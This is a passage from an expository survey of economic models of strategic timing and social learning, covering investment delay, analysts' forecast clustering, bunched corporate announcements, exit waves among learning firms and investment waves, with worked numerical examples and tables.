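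The simulation ran for 1,000 periods:

| | Firms can't wait | Can wait, *δ* = 0.9 | Can wait, *δ* = 0.7 | Can wait, *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms investing | 54.9 | 33.3 | 38.3 | 43.2 |
| Chance that returns are low and a given firm invests | 13.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Chance that returns are high and a given firm stays out | 9.4% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 14.2% |
| Average total payoff per period | 14.0 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 |

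With *δ* = 0.9, the option to wait reduces investment by about 40 percent but leaves firms slightly better off, because they avoid nearly all the bad opportunities even though they miss many good ones. In general, firms can do better with or without the option, and their payoff doesn't rise or fall steadily with patience.

Peck and Yang acknowledge that their model can't explain, as Veldkamp's can, why booms build slowly and end suddenly. Their model better explains why forecasters disagree most near the bottom of a recession, because its firms, unlike Veldkamp's investors, have private information.

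### When information takes work to obtain

Firms often have to pay for information. An oil company surveys the seabed before it drills, and a venture capitalist investigates a start-up before putting money in. *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023) studies two firms that decide how hard to look for a signal about a project and when to invest. Each firm can obtain at most one signal, which arrives at a random time, and each sees only whether the other has invested.

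The game has exactly three equilibria. In the symmetric one, both firms search as hard as they can and invest as soon as they get a good signal, so the delay at the centre of Chamley and Gale's model disappears. But each firm grows more pessimistic the longer the other goes without investing. If neither has invested by a certain date, a firm that still has no signal stops searching.

In the other two equilibria, one firm leads and the other follows. The leader keeps searching until it gets a signal and invests at once if the signal is good. If searching is cheap, the follower searches too but delays investing when it gets a good signal. If searching is expensive, the follower leaves the searching to the leader.

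The symmetric equilibrium produces more information early, while having a leader and a follower produces more later. Patient firms therefore do better in total with a leader, while impatient firms do better with symmetric behaviour if searching is expensive enough. In Wang's model, by contrast, taking turns is always more efficient than randomising.

Patience also affects whether the two investments come close together. After one firm invests, a patient firm without a signal keeps searching until it gets one. An impatient firm invests immediately unless it already has a bad signal.

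In other settings, firms learn by trying something repeatedly. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) considers players who see whether others are using a risky option but not whether it has succeeded. If one player has tried it several times and will now switch to a safe alternative for good unless she has had a success, her next choice will show whether she has had one. The other player therefore has less reason to experiment himself. Suppose a good option succeeds in one trial out of five, a trial of a bad option loses as much as a trial of a good one gains on average, and *δ* = 0.9. If she has never tried the option, he needs to be at least 26 percent sure that it is good before he will try it. This threshold rises to 39 percent after she has tried it five times and to 46 percent after ten.

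## Why forecasters who choose their moment give similar forecasts

Most investors in the models above can only go ahead or hold back. But the forecasters Gul and Lundholm studied can name any number, so a precise forecast may reveal everything the forecaster knew.

### Two forecasters and one project

In their model, two players each hold a signal about the value of a project. Each publishes one forecast when she chooses, and loses by being wrong and by being late. Aghamolla (2016), in *Essay on Analyst Herding*, notes two further assumptions. The players differ only in their signals, which come from a uniform distribution, and a player loses more by waiting when the project's value is higher. The second assumption makes sense if, say, delaying a large project by a month forgoes more profit than delaying a small one.

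Real stock analysts can revise their forecasts, so treating publication as irreversible is a simplification. However, Kim, Lobo and Song (2011), in *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability*, point out that frequent revisions can hurt an analyst's reputation, because they suggest that her earlier information was poor. Analysts also have a reason to publish early, since doing so can bring their brokerage firm more trading and therefore more commissions.

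### An illustration with invented payoffs

Suppose each player's signal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, and the project's value *v* is the sum of the two signals. A player who publishes a forecast at time *t* loses

(*v* − forecast)² + *c* × *v* × *t*,

where *c* sets the cost of delay.

Suppose also that players with higher signals publish their forecasts earlier. If nobody has published by the time a player with signal *s* is due to, the other signal must be lower than hers. It is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *s* and averages *s*/2, so her best forecast is *s* + *s*/2 = 3*s*/2.

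We can find when a player with signal *s* will forecast by comparing the gain and the cost of waiting slightly longer. The extra wait is just long enough for another player with a signal between *s* − *d* and *s* to forecast, where *d* is very small.

- The other player has such a signal with probability *d*/*s*. The true value is then almost exactly 2*s*, so a forecast of 3*s*/2 would have been wrong by *s*/2. By waiting, our player avoids a squared error of *s*²/4. Her expected saving is (*d*/*s*) × (*s*²/4) = *sd*/4.
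- The expected value of the project is 3*s*/2, so the wait costs *c* × (3*s*/2) × the extra time.

The two are equal when the extra time is *d*/(6*c*). Players therefore come due at a steady pace as the signal falls. Someone with a signal of 1 can't gain by waiting for a higher one and forecasts immediately, so a player with signal *s* waits until

*t* = (1 − *s*) ÷ (6*c*).

Nobody gains by departing from this schedule. When players with signal *x* are due, waiting a little longer saves everybody *xd*/4. The cost of waiting for a player with signal *s* is (*s* + *x*/2) × *d*/6, because she expects the project to be worth *s* + *x*/2. The saving exceeds the cost only while *x* is above *s*, so she waits until *x* falls to *s*, as the schedule prescribes.

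When the first forecast appears, the other player can divide it by 1.5 to recover the signal behind it. She now knows both signals, and waiting longer would only cost her money. She therefore publishes the exact value immediately.

If *c* is 1/600 per day, a player with signal *s* waits 100 × (1 − *s*) days, and each day without a forecast rules out another hundredth of the range of signals. If two players have signals of 0.8 and 0.3, neither forecasts for 20 days. The first then forecasts 1.2, and the second immediately publishes the correct figure, 1.1. If both had to forecast on the first day, each would add 0.5 for the other's unknown signal, and they would forecast 1.3 and 0.8.

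The passage of time reveals information here, as the falling price does in Bulow and Klemperer's sale, where each price that passes without a purchase rules out the highest remaining valuations. Smith treats Bulow and Klemperer's frenzies as an extreme form of the clustering in Gul and Lundholm's model. He also observes that people in both models face no penalty for acting together. The second forecaster, for example, loses nothing by publishing a number close to the first.

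### How much closer the forecasts are

The average gap between the two forecasts depends on who can see what:

| | Average gap | Squared errors of both players | Delay costs of both players | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forecast at the start | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Fixed order, no delay | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Free timing | 1/6 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

When both players forecast at the start, each adds 0.5 to her own signal, so the gap between their forecasts is the difference between their signals. In a fixed order, the first player still adds 0.5, but the second knows both signals, so the gap is the distance between the second signal and 0.5, which averages 1/4. With free timing, the first player has the higher signal, *s*. The other signal could be anywhere from 0 to *s*, so she guesses *s*/2, and her guess is off by *s*/4 on average. The higher of two signals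 averages 2/3, so the average gap is 1/6.

The first step, from 1/3 to 1/4, comes from ordinary observational learning, which also occurs in a queue. The second step comes from letting forecasters choose when to act, and Gul and Lundholm trace this effect to two causes.

One reason is that the first forecaster learns from the other player's silence that the other signal is lower than hers. Suppose the player with the higher signal went first but added 0.5, as if she knew nothing about the other signal. The average gap between the forecasts would be 1/4, the same as in a fixed order. She would usually guess too high, because the lower of two signals averages 1/3. When she allows for the silence, the average gap falls to 1/6.

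The other cause is that the most extreme information comes out first. To isolate this effect, suppose that the player whose signal is further from 0.5 has to forecast first. She then knows that the other signal is closer to 0.5 than hers, but not on which side, so her best guess of it is still 0.5 and she makes the same forecast as she would in a fixed order. But the average gap falls to 1/6, because the signal she has to guess is now the one closer to 0.5. If the player with that signal went first instead, the gap would be 1/3, as large as when neither player sees the other's forecast.

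In the illustration, both causes depend on the same fact. Once the forecaster with the higher signal is due to forecast, the other signal can only lie in a narrower range than before, and the first forecaster knows this.

The table also shows that free timing halves the remaining errors compared with a fixed order, but the players lose more by waiting than they gain in accuracy. This is still true if the delay cost *c* doubles, because the players then wait half as long, and both their forecasts and their total delay costs stay the same. In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) describes the players in Gul and Lundholm's model as reaching the best choice after minimal delay. That would be too generous a description of the illustration, where the players lose twice as much from delay as from the remaining errors.

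The players would do better in total if they could settle who goes first. The fixed order is another equilibrium of the same game. If one player always forecasts at the start, the other does best to wait for her, and if the other always waits, the first gains nothing by delaying. Aghamolla notes that Gul and Lundholm's model also has many asymmetric equilibria besides the symmetric one they focus on. Their result therefore fits forecasters with no settled leader better than a profession in which everyone waits for the same well-known analyst.

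### Why it looks like a cascade

An outsider watching the players with signals of 0.8 and 0.3 would see no forecast for 20 days, then one of 1.2, and almost immediately another of 1.1. The outsider might naturally conclude that the second player had been waiting to copy someone.

But the second forecast depends fully on the follower's own signal. If her signal had been 0.6 instead of 0.3, she would have published 1.4, whereas in an informational cascade she would have published 1.2 in either case. The two explanations also differ in how accurate the second forecast should be. Someone who copies the leader makes the same error as the leader, but the follower in the illustration makes no error.

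Sgroi attributes the difference from the queue models to the combination of a richer choice of actions and the freedom to choose when to act. In the illustration, observers can infer the leader's signal from the forecast. They could also infer it from the date alone, because only a player with a signal of 0.8 publishes on day 20.

### How the result depends on the cost of delay

The order of the forecasts comes from the assumption that players lose more from delay when the project is worth more. A player with a high signal expects a high value, so she is the more impatient of the two.

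In some settings, delay may do more harm when the news is bad, for instance when a lender needs a forecast before a weak borrower runs out of money. If the delay cost in the illustration is *c* × (2 − *v*) × *t*, players with the lowest signals go first, each day without a forecast rules out more of the low signals, and the average gap is again 1/6. Gul and Lundholm find that under a large class of delay costs, players with the most extreme information act first, so clustering doesn't depend on good news being more urgent.

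This result requires the penalty for delay to depend on what a player knows. Suppose the penalty is *c* × *t* whatever the project is worth. Because the signals are independent, a player with a high signal has no reason to expect the other to move sooner or to have more to teach her, and now she has no extra reason to hurry either. In one equilibrium, both players ignore their signals when choosing a date. If *c* is 1/600 per day, each publishes with 2 percent probability each day until someone has published. Waiting a day then carries a penalty of 1/600 and gives a player a 1/50 chance of avoiding an average squared error of 1/12, so the expected gain is also 1/600. The players learn nothing about each other's signals from silence, so the first forecaster adds 0.5 for the other's signal, and the average gap between forecasts goes back to 1/4.

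In Smith's model of a financial market, traders with strong signals hurry even without a cost of delay, because all their signals reflect the value of the same asset. A trader with very good news therefore expects others to have good news too. Gul and Lundholm's forecasters can't reason this way, so the order in which they act has to come from the cost of delay.

### More than two forecasters

In the 1992 version of Gul and Lundholm's model, as Smith describes it, any number of players try to predict the sum of all their signals as soon as possible. The players with the highest signals still go first, but the others no longer follow immediately.

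Extending the illustration to three players shows why. Let their signals be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with the same cost of delay as before. By the same comparison of gain and cost, the player with 0.8 now waits until day 30 and forecasts 1.6, which is her own signal plus 0.4 for each of the others. The other two now know her signal but not each other's, so they are back in a two-player game. The player with 0.6 waits another 11 days and forecasts 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. The last player then has nothing more to learn and immediately publishes the true value, 1.5. If all three had forecast at the start, their figures would have been 1.8, 1.6 and 1.1. Letting players choose when to forecast brings their figures much closer together, and two of the three forecasts come out on the same date.

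Each player in this example reveals her signal, because she eventually has to speak and can express exactly what she thinks. In larger groups, the incentive to free-ride may prevail. Aghamolla and Hashimoto (2020), in *Information arrival, delay, and clustering in financial markets with dynamic freeriding*, study people who obtain information privately and then decide when to reveal it by acting, such as analysts publishing forecasts, companies going public, and mutual funds investing. In large populations, a few people provide significant information and the vast majority free-ride on them. This resembles Chamley and Gale's finding that in a large group, extra players only add to the number who delay. If the free-riding result holds for analysts, agreement among forty of them may rest on information from only a few.

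### Analysts who may know nothing

Gul and Lundholm's players always have a signal, and each knows that the other has one. But a silent analyst might have nothing to report. Aghamolla's model allows for this, so an informed analyst can pass for an uninformed one by staying quiet.

Two analysts cover a firm with two divisions, and each may have information about one of them. Both must forecast the value of the whole firm. An analyst who publishes a forecast at time *t* gets

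[*R* − (forecast − value)²] × *e*^(−*rt*),

where *R* is a fixed reward and *r* measures her impatience. In contrast to Gul and Lundholm's model, the cost of waiting doesn't depend on what the firm is worth.

The reward is high enough for an informed analyst to profit from publishing first, but too low for an uninformed one. An uninformed analyst therefore waits for the other to publish and then repeats the other's forecast. An informed analyst who sees a forecast combines it with her own information.

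Suppose, for example, that the uncertainty about each division has a variance of 1, an informed analyst knows her own division's value exactly, and *R* is 1.5. An informed analyst then expects a payoff of 0.5 if she leads, because she has to guess the other division's value, and 1.5 if she follows another informed analyst. If she discounts the future at 10 percent a week, delaying by a week when she is about to lead lowers her expected payoff by 0.05. She is willing to wait only if there is at least a 5 percent chance per week that the other analyst will publish and save her the expected error of 1. In equilibrium, both analysts randomise when they publish so that this chance stays at exactly 5 percent.

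The two forecasters can't use fixed dates instead. If one planned to publish on a certain day, the other would wait until just after it, and the first would then do better to publish at the start. But if the first were expected to publish at the start and didn't, the other would conclude that she knew nothing and stop waiting, so the first would gain by holding back.

The longer neither analyst publishes a forecast, the more convinced each becomes that the other has no signal. If each has a 20 percent chance of being uninformed at the start, then after 14 weeks of silence each puts the chance that the other is uninformed at 40 percent. After 32 weeks it reaches 100 percent, because any informed analyst would have published by then. Silence in this model is therefore evidence about whether the other analyst has a signal, while in Gul and Lundholm's model it is evidence about whether her signal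 is high or low.

Forecasts cluster in time because the second comes immediately after the first. They may also be identical if the follower is uninformed. Even then, she isn't herding in Gul and Lundholm's sense, because she has no information of her own to ignore. But an outside observer couldn't distinguish her from an analyst who ignored good information.

Small differences between the analysts can have large effects on who publishes first. Suppose one is informed with a probability of 90 percent and the other with a probability of 80 percent, and they are otherwise alike. By Aghamolla's formula, the analyst more likely to be informed publishes immediately half the time. She is in a weaker position to outwait the other because she has to stay silent longer before she seems uninformed. The chance of an immediate forecast offsets this, because if she doesn't publish at the start, the probability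 that she is uninformed rises from 10 to 20 percent, the same as the other analyst's.

Analysts with more precise information also tend to go first. More surprisingly, an analyst tends to go first when her division is harder for outsiders to judge, because her colleague has more to learn from her and is more willing to wait.

An analyst may therefore not want to be too well informed. In Aghamolla's model, both analysts choose how likely they are to receive a signal, at no cost, and each sees the other's choice. Neither chooses to be certain of receiving one, because each would like to be slightly less likely to receive one than the other, who would then publish sooner. Analysts in the model also accept jobs that give them a reason to bias their forecasts, because an analyst who may be biased tends to forecast later.

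### Clusters without learning from one another

Forecast dates can also bunch when analysts learn little or nothing from each other's forecasts. In Guttman's *The timing of analysts' earnings forecasts* (2010), each analyst's information becomes more precise over time, but a forecast is worth less as more becomes publicly known. An analyst must therefore weigh the accuracy gained by waiting against the risk of telling people what they already know. Aghamolla points out that several of the results hold even for a single analyst, who has nobody to learn from.

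According to Kim and colleagues, the forecast dates in Guttman's model cluster if the analysts are sufficiently alike and separate if they are sufficiently different. Analysts who start with precise information forecast early, and those who learn fast forecast late. The dates seem to cluster mainly because analysts with similar trade-offs choose similar times. A rival's forecast presumably adds to what the public knows, so a similar analyst would have little reason to keep waiting.

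In Gul and Lundholm's model, two players who differ only in their signals publish together because one has been waiting for the other. Similar analysts in Guttman's model, by contrast, might publish in the same week even if none of them could read the others' work.

The best analysts can also forecast last. Kim and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Chen in which analysts time their forecasts to convince the public that they are skilled. Those who already have a good reputation do best by waiting, since they have little to gain from taking a risk. In Aghamolla's model, and in Zhang's model of investment, the better-informed tend to act first because they have less to learn by waiting. The order to expect depends on whether analysts care more about being right soon or about looking skilled.

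### Why bad announcements come together

Company managers also choose when to reveal what they know, but they care more about their share price than about accuracy. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, presents a model to explain why several firms in an industry often release bad news at the same time, while good news doesn't cluster.

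In the model, investors can't be sure whether a manager has learned anything yet, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and let them think there is no news. Eventually, public news about the market arrives and also affects what investors think of firms that have stayed silent.

Suppose shares in silent firms trade at 40, and a manager who knows that her firm is worth 35 says nothing. Then bad news about the industry reduces the price of silent firms to 30. Her figure is now better than investors assume, so she announces it. If ten managers were concealing similar figures, all ten have the same reason to announce them on the same day. Good news about the industry has no such effect, because if it raises the price of silent firms to 50, these managers have even more reason to keep quiet.

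Managers with moderately good news may also wait, because an announcement is irreversible. Suppose another manager's firm is worth 45, and public news due in a month is equally likely to move the price of silent firms to 30 or to 50. If she announces now, her shares trade at 45. If she waits, they trade at 40 for a month. After that, she can stay silent at 50 if the news is good or announce her 45 if it is bad, for an average of 47.5. Waiting therefore lowers her share price by 5 for one month and raises it by an average of 2.5 in each later month, so waiting is better if more than two months will pass between the public news and the day everybody learns the firm's true value. Acharya explains that this can lead to a blackout before public news, during which firms volunteer nothing.

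The managers in this model don't need to learn from one another. An outside event prompts them to announce older information that they had withheld, much as Caplin and Leahy's firms withhold their reports until the first suspensions. Bad public news therefore lowers many share prices together as each firm adds its own disappointing figures. Good public news has no matching effect, so share prices in the model move together more closely when they fall than when they rise.

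## How exit waves arise among many players who keep learning

Gul and Lundholm's forecasters each start with one signal and then learn only from one another. A firm that has just entered a new market keeps learning on its own, because each month it either gets customers or doesn't. It also sees whether its rivals are still open, and when one closes, it may decide to close the same day.

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, studied this situation with two players. (A one-armed bandit is a slot machine, and the player decides when to stop playing.) The project is either good for both players or bad for both, and quitting is final. Each sees whether the other has quit, but not what the other has earned. They proved that in every equilibrium, each player follows a cutoff rule and quits once she is pessimistic enough about the project.

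### How one exit causes another

Suppose two firms, A and B, enter a market that has a one-in-three chance of being good. Staying open costs $1 million a month. In a good market, a firm without customers has a 10 percent chance each month of getting its first customer, which proves that the market is good and makes the firm worth $50 million. In a bad market, no customers ever come.

A firm on its own would compare the $1 million with the expected value of another month, which is *p* × 0.1 × $50 million if *p* is the chance of a good market. The firm should therefore leave when *p* falls to 20 percent. Each month without a customer lowers the odds of a good market by about a tenth. The odds start at 1 to 2 and reach 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance, after about seven months. By then, half of the firms in a good market would have had a customer.

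Suppose A closes at this point. B learns that A had no customers, which was certain if the market was bad but only 50 percent likely if it was good. B's odds that the market is good halve to 1 to 8, a probability of 11 percent, and B closes at once.

Watching a rival doesn't change the belief at which a firm leaves. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) explains why. If B waits another day, the only event it might see at A is A closing, which would be bad news and only confirm B's decision to leave. The extra day is therefore worth no more to B than to a firm with no rival to watch, so B leaves at 20 percent in both cases. But B's belief may take longer to fall that far when it has a rival, because a rival that stays open when it might have closed is mildly good news.

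The result requires that what is good for one firm is likely to be good for the other. If two laboratories test competing theories and at most one can be right, one laboratory's exit is good news for the other. Each then keeps going even after its confidence in its theory falls below the level at which it would quit if it were alone.

### Why identical firms leave at random

Murto and Välimäki (2010; journal version 2011) allow any number of players in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*. An overall state, high or low, determines how likely each player is to be a "good type". Good types receive good signals at a constant average rate, and bad types never receive any. A player who receives even one signal knows she is a good type and never leaves. A player without a signal is uninformed and grows more pessimistic over time. Players see who has left but not each other's signals.

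In the simplest case, all the players are of the same type, as in the example. *Learning in a Model of Exit* (Murto and Välimäki, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, covers only this case and gives short formulas for it. If 101 firms enter the market instead of two, then after seven months every firm without a customer believes there is a 20 percent chance that the market is good.

They can't all leave at this point. If they did, a firm that stayed open for one more day, at a cost of about $33,000, would see whether anyone else was still there. In a good market, about half the firms would be. If firms discount the future at 1 percent a month, one that knows the market is good is worth about $36 million even before its first customer. A one-in-five chance of learning that the market is good is worth far more than $33,000, so the firm would wait.

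They can't all plan to stay either, because each would then do better by leaving. So in a symmetric equilibrium they have to randomise, as Chamley and Gale's investors do.

While nobody leaves, the uninformed firms' belief has to stay at exactly 20 percent. At any higher belief they would all strictly prefer to stay, and at a lower one the slow trickle of exits would teach them too little to make waiting worthwhile. A month without a customer lowers a firm's odds by about a tenth, so a month in which no rival leaves has to raise them by the same proportion. Each uninformed firm must then leave at a rate of

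*λ* ÷ [(*n* − 1) × *q*],

where *λ* is the rate at which a firm in a good market gets customers, *n* is the number of firms still open, and *q* is the chance that a firm in a good market has had a customer by now. In the example, this is 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 0.2 percent a month. At first, a bad market therefore sees an exit about once every five months. A good market sees one about every ten months, because only half of its firms are uninformed.

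Murto and Välimäki call this trickle of exits the flow mode. If firms can reconsider every day instead of every month, the chance of an exit at each decision point shrinks accordingly. After an exit, the game switches to an exit wave, in which the chance that another firm leaves stays well above zero however short the time between decisions.

### One wave, round by round

The first exit lowers every uninformed firm's belief from 20 to 11 percent. Each would now leave if it were alone. They still can't all leave at once, because a firm that stayed a moment longer would see how many remained. They randomise again, with a much higher probability of leaving. That probability must be just high enough that if nobody leaves, the good news raises their beliefs back to 20 percent.

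For this to happen, the odds of a good market must double from 1:8 to 1:4, so a round without exits has to be twice as likely in a good market as in a bad one. When the group is large, the number of firms that leave follows a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used to count rare events among many candidates. A bad market averages 1.39 exits, which gives a 25 percent chance of none, while a good market averages 0.69, which gives a 50 percent chance.

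If some firms do leave, the next round depends only on how many:

| Exits in the last round | Belief that the market is good | Average exits in the next round, bad market | Average exits in the next round, good market | Chance that the wave stops, bad market | Chance that the wave stops, good market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.77 | 1.39 | 6% | 25% |
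| 3 | 3.0% | 4.16 | 2.08 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6.93 | 3.47 | 0.1% | 3% |

In a short wave, one firm might leave, lowering the others' belief to 11 percent. Two more then leave, and it falls to 6 percent. In the next round only one leaves, fewer than firms would expect in a bad market, so their belief rises back to 11 percent. Then nobody leaves, and it returns to 20 percent. Four firms have closed, perhaps within an afternoon, and the remaining uninformed firms are as optimistic as they were before.

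The wave spreads like an infection. Each exit leads to 1.39 more on average in a bad market and 0.69 in a good one. In a good market it therefore dies out, after 3.3 exits on average. In a bad market it may die out by luck while it is still small. The chance *x* that this happens must satisfy

*x* = *e*^(−1.39 × (1 − *x*)),

which gives *x* = 1/2. Otherwise the wave grows until every firm has left, which Murto and Välimäki call a collapse. (The stop-or-continue logic resembles that of Bulow and Klemperer's frenzies, but those come from scarcity, and here nobody's exit changes what the market is worth to the others.)

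In general, a wave in a large bad market ends in collapse with probability *q*. As time passes, a firm in a good market becomes more likely to have had a customer, so an exit is stronger evidence that the market is bad. Waves also become rarer. By month 16, when *q* has reached 80 percent, four out of five waves in a large bad market would end in collapse.

A good market can collapse in a small group too. Suppose there are three firms and one leaves just after month seven. If the other two have no customers, each leaves with probability 2/3, and if only one of them leaves, the other follows immediately. The chance that both stay is 1/9, even if the market is good.

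### Why very large groups are still unpredictable

In a large bad market, waves begin at a rate of *λ*/*q*, and a share *q* of them end in collapse, so collapses arrive at a rate of *λ*, or 10 percent a month. This is also the rate at which an uninformed firm in a good market gets its first customer. If a firm has seen neither a collapse nor a customer, the two absences offset each other as evidence, and its belief stays at 20 percent.

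Firms that couldn't see each other would all have left in month seven. The collapse comes ten months after that on average, but in almost 10 percent of cases it comes within a month, and in 5 percent it comes more than 30 months later.

Luck doesn't average out, even among thousands of firms. Together they know almost for certain whether the market is good, because in month seven about half of them would have customers if it were and none would if it weren't. But this knowledge becomes public only through exits. Murto and Välimäki prove that a limited number of exits, which doesn't depend on the size of the group, is enough to reveal the truth with near certainty. What happens in the market therefore depends on the random choices of a handful of firms, whether there are a thousand or a million in total.

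In a good market, half of the firms would mistakenly leave in month seven if they couldn't see one another. When they can see one another, fewer than two firms ever leave on average, however large the group, and half the time none do.

Almost everybody therefore ends up doing the right thing, but the firms are no better off than if they had ignored one another. In month seven, an uninformed firm has a one in five chance of being in a good market, where staying is worth $36.4 million to it on average. If the market is bad, staying until the collapse costs it $9.1 million. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both $7.3 million, so the firms lose as much by staying too long in bad markets as they gain by not leaving good ones by mistake.

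Murto and Välimäki explain why earlier models don't have this lasting randomness. In Caplin and Leahy's basic model, there are so many firms that the first suspensions reveal the state of demand. In the 2007 model by Rosenberg and colleagues, a player's first results can be bad enough to make her quit whatever the others do, so with many players, the number who quit after the first period would reveal the truth. In Murto and Välimäki's model, it takes time for anyone to become pessimistic enough to leave, and then information comes out at a moderate rate.

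Private experience also rules out the permanent standstill that can occur in Chamley and Gale's model. A firm that keeps paying $1 million a month without getting a customer can't stay undecided unless it keeps receiving good news from elsewhere, so the others have to keep revealing information.

### When the market is strong but the product isn't

In the full model, a firm may fail in a strong market because customers don't like its product. A firm can therefore learn about the market from other firms' exits, but not about its own product.

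Suppose that two thirds of firms have an appealing product if demand is strong and one third do if demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and the other numbers are the same as before. A firm without customers should still leave when it is only 20 percent sure that its product appeals. It would reach this point in month 7 if it knew that demand was weak, and in month 21 if it knew that demand was strong. A firm that doesn't know how strong demand is, and can't see the other firms, reaches it in month 14.

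In equilibrium, nobody leaves before month 14. If demand is weak, this is seven months too late for the firms without customers. From then on, waves begin at random, and the rate of collapse starts at 30 percent a month and rises without limit as month 21 approaches. If demand is strong, nearly all the firms without customers stay until month 21, which is when they should leave.

Observing others therefore helps firms with an appealing product, because they are less likely to leave before their first customer arrives, but hurts firms with an unappealing one, because it encourages them to keep spending money.

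### A fixed order, competition and other complications

The firms would do better if they left in an agreed order. In month seven, the first firm on the list would close if it had no customers, then the second, and so on. The first firm to stay open on its turn would reveal that it had a customer, and every firm after it would stay too. In the example, only one firm on average would leave a good market by mistake, and a bad market would empty immediately. Murto and Välimäki show that when firms can react quickly enough, no other equilibrium gives them a higher total payoff. For an uninformed firm near the end of a long list, the agreed order is worth about $7.3 million more than the random version, although the first firm gains nothing. Even so, no firm leaves a bad market before month seven, although they could all have left much sooner if they had pooled what they knew.

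The least realistic assumption is that firms don't compete, so one firm's exit brings the others no extra business. The 2006 version argues informally that exit waves survive some competition, as long as a good market is profitable even with every firm in it. A wave would stop more easily under competition, because each exit would make the market more attractive to the remaining firms, and they would need less optimism to stay. The later version is more cautious, describing competition as a challenging extension that would probably need quite different methods with more than two players.

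Two other complications matter less, and waves still occur with either one. If customers sometimes turn up in bad markets too, no firm can be completely sure that the market is good, but the firms with the fewest customers randomise and the rest watch them. If each firm has its own running costs and keeps them secret, no firm has to randomise, because those with the highest costs leave first. Firms with many customers or low costs now gain from the others' exits, since they can watch less fortunate firms decide first.

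### Investing together at the wrong time

The same mathematics describes firms that test a project before investing in it. If only bad projects have breakdowns, a month without one is good news, and the firms invest in waves instead of leaving in waves. Their private information is about whether to invest. *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information* (Murto and Välimäki, 2013) studies firms whose private information is about the best time to invest. Each firm starts with one private signal and then learns only from the others' investments.

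In equilibrium, each firm plans to invest at the date that would be best if its own signal favoured early investment more strongly than that of any other firm still waiting. As long as nobody invests, the firms infer that the others' signals favour waiting, and they postpone their own dates. When one firm invests, the others realise that the best date may be earlier than they thought. Some of them invest at once, which starts a wave.

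Suppose the best date to launch a product is either today or a year from now, with equal probability. Each firm has a report that is right 80 percent of the time, and a firm's loss is the square of the distance, in years, between its launch and the best date. To minimize its expected loss, a firm should launch when the fraction of the year that has passed equals the probability it gives to the later date. A firm with a report of "today" gives the later date a 20 percent probability, so if it were alone it would launch after 73 days.

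In a large group, nobody launches before day 73. After that, firms with "today" reports become less sure of them the longer nobody launches, and their estimates rise in step with the date. If today was in fact the right date, everybody eventually launches in a wave. This has an even chance of taking more than four months and a one-in-four chance of taking more than six. If the later date was right, almost everybody waits the full year.

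| Average loss | Best date is today | Best date is in a year | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses only its own report | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Firms see one another's launches | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Firms share all their reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When firms can see each other's launches, they do worse if the right date is today and much better if it is a year away. On average they gain, unlike those in the exit game. A firm whose report favours the later date can watch how firms with the opposite report behave before it has to decide.

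In a large group, almost all firms invest at the same moment, which is random and usually too late. Only the few firms with the most extreme signals determine when it comes. Murto and Välimäki show that watching them is like timing how long a few light bulbs last to estimate how quickly that kind of bulb burns out. Each new observation may move the estimated best date earlier or later. Firms can wait if the estimate moves later, but they can't go back if it moves to a date that has already passed. The *n*th firm therefore invests at the latest of the first *n* estimates. Although each estimate is unbiased, the latest of several tends to be too late.

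Chamley and Gale's model is a special case in which the best date to act is either now or never, so if firms can react instantly, everything happens at the start.

The game can also have less informative equilibria. If the evidence so far makes every remaining firm willing to invest immediately, they may all do so whatever their signals. None would gain by waiting, because no other firm would be left to learn from. Murto and Välimäki show that the firms are better off in the equilibrium with waves.

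### Choosing what to do as well as when

In Hauser and colleagues' model, each player chooses when to act and which of two actions to take, such as which of two technical standards to back. The right choice yields a payoff of 1 and the wrong one yields 0, and players discount the future. Both choices are equally likely to be right at first, and each player has one private signal.

Suppose the strongest signals are right 70 percent of the time. In the rush equilibrium, a player with one of these signals moves first, and everybody else copies her at once. A player with an equally strong opposing signal now thinks the leader has a 50 percent chance of being right, so she is willing to follow. Everyone else thinks the leader is more likely right than wrong. Nobody gains by waiting, because the others are about to follow whatever their own signals, so their actions would reveal nothing. The whole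 group is therefore wrong whenever the leader is, which happens 30 percent of the time.

In the informative equilibrium, the players with the strongest signals on each side are indifferent between acting and waiting, and everyone else waits. Now and then one of them acts, which moves public opinion from 50 to 70 percent in favour of her choice and sets off a wave. In a large group, 40 percent of these waves end with nearly everybody making the same choice, which is almost certainly right. After the other 60 percent, public opinion returns to 50 percent and the waiting resumes.

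The delay can be long. A player who is 70 percent sure can take an expected payoff of 0.7 today, or wait for the truth and get 1 later. She is indifferent if the truth comes out so slowly that the later 1 is worth only 0.7 today. If she discounts at 10 percent a year, this takes 4.3 years on average. If the strongest signals were right 90 percent of the time instead of 70, it would take 1.1 years, because a more confident player already expects a higher payoff today and will accept only a shorter wait. Only players with weaker signals gain from waiting.

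Hauser and colleagues found it hard to prove that this equilibrium exists. In continuous time, a player may want to act the instant after someone else, but there is no first instant after any given one. They therefore divide time into very short periods and add a temporary rule that nobody may act against her own signal until several players have moved. In a large group the rule makes no difference, because a player who wanted to break it would lose almost nothing by waiting a moment to learn more. The project is still active, and Välimäki was due to present it at a seminar in Toulouse in April 2026.

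### Two rivals of unequal size

Competition changes what a firm wants its rival to believe. In *Exit Dilemma*, Cetemen and Margaria (2024) study two firms in a market that declines at random. Each firm learns about the state of the market from whether customers arrive, and sees whether the other stays or leaves.

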